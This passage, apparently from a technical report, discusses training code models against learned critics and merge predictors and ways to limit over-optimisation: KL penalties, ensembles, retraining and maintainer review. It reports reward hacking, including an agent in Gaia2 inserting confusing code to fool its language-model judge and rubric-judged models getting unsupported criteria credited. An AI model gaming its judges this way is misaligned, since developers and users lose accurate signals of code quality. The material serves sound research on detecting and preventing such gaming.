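advantage = A + 0.5 ρ S

A is the usual advantage based on test results, S is the critic's standardised score, and ρ is the rank correlation between the critic's scores and the test results in that group. If the critic's ranking is unrelated to the test results, ρ is near zero and the critic has little effect. Across six programming benchmarks, this method raised the average success rate of an 8-billion-parameter model from 44.9% with tests alone to 48.3%. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of repository tasks, the rate rose from 14.6% to 18.3%.

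A merge predictor in the critic's place could still favour presentation among the patches that pass. Suppose two of four attempts pass, and the predictor gives the passing ones 0.9 and 0.6 and the failing ones 0.4 and 0.1. Spearman's rank correlation (ρ) between the scores and the test results is 0.89, and the two passing attempts get advantages of 1.61 and 1.15. The test results don't support this difference, which could come entirely from nicer comments. If all four attempts pass, the correlation is undefined, so the method provides no basis for trusting the predictor, although a merge predictor would be most useful in these cases.

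### Limiting drift from the starting model

Developers often subtract a penalty as the model moves away from its starting point:

reward = score − λ log(P_new(output) / P_start(output))

A larger λ keeps the model closer to its original behaviour. Cao and He use a small penalty to stop the model from drifting into styles that the critic scores too highly, but they attribute their gains to other parts of the method. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like stopping training early. At any given KL, the large model's score was about the same with or without the penalty, though they caution that this may depend on the training settings.

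A penalty therefore needs a sensible limit, which can't be set from the amount of data alone. With 8,000 comparisons, log M is about 9, and best-of-n selection would need more than 20,000 candidates to reach a KL of 9. In the presentation example, quality peaks at a KL of only about 1.4. Aouad and colleagues assume in their rule that the labels reflect the right goal, so the rule can't account for a shared preference for presentation.

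### Ensembles and separate checks

An ensemble combines the scores of several predictors, for instance by taking the average or the lowest, so that a patch has to do well with all of them. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work in which ensembles reduced over-optimisation. According to the title of one study they cite, ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

Merge predictors trained on the same records are likely to share their mistakes. Suppose each predictor in the best-of-eight example also has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. Selecting with one predictor raises quality by 0.24, and selecting with the average of five raises it by 0.30. Averaging an unlimited number would raise it by only 0.32, because every predictor still rewards presentation.

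Checks of different kinds may help more. In *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, an agent in training learned to insert strings of increasingly complex code that confused the language model judging its work. Adding a separate check of the output's style stopped this. Microsoft's researchers added a second judge that could reject an edit for misplaced insertions even if the main judge had approved it. They didn't test the second judge's effect separately.

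Models can still game a more accurate judge to some extent. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on medical and science questions using a judge that agreed with a reference panel 92% of the time. Of the criteria that the judge newly counted as met during training, the panel rejected 15% to 21% in medicine and 19% to 28% in science.

### Retraining on the model's own outputs

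As the code-writing model changes, its patches look less like those the predictor learned from. The Qwen Team argue that no fixed reward stays effective as a model improves, so developers have to keep updating the judge. Cao and He update their critic on the same attempts they use to train the code-writing model. Jackson and colleagues can release a new version of Composer about every five hours, which keeps the feedback close to the current model's behaviour. They warn that training on an older version's outputs increases the risk of over-optimisation.

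Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of retraining the reward model in rounds. If the same total distance d is split over k rounds, their formula becomes

R = d (α − β log d + β log k)

Four rounds would therefore add about 1.39βd to the final gain, assuming that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances can be added together. Retraining leaves α unchanged, so it can delay the decline in quality but does not recover the effort that selection wastes on noise.

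New labels are hard to get for a merge predictor. Cao and He can label any number of new attempts by running tests, and Cursor has its users' responses, but a merge predictor needs people to judge the code-generating model's latest patches. Retraining the predictor on old pull requests doesn't show how people would judge those patches.

### Stopping on fresh maintainer verdicts

The most direct safeguard is to have maintainers judge patches from several points in training, without seeing the scores, and to end training when their acceptance rate stops rising. Later merges alone aren't a good substitute for these judgments. *Merged, Not Measured* cites a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents in which merging was a weak indicator of subsequent code quality.

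No published experiment seems to have tested this stopping rule with maintainers, but Microsoft's researchers randomly assigned users to different versions of their editing model in live experiments to decide which to release. In one round, two versions met all the numerical criteria, but people who tried them found duplicated code, misplaced insertions and too many suggestions. Across 20 live experiments, none of the main correlations between offline benchmark scores and users' behaviour was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

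Detecting a small change in acceptance takes many fresh verdicts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40%, a developer would need maintainers to judge about 390 independent patches from each of two model versions. The total, about 780, is more than twice the number METR's maintainers reviewed. Warning signs that take less effort to check, such as a sudden rise in description length, comments per line or tests that pass on the original code, can help the developer decide when to ask for reviews.

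The verdicts used to choose a version can't also give an unbiased estimate of its quality, because the chosen version may have done well partly by luck. Microsoft's researchers raise the same concern about 19 test cases they used to select versions. The developer therefore needs another set of maintainer reviews, on new tasks, to measure how good the final model is.
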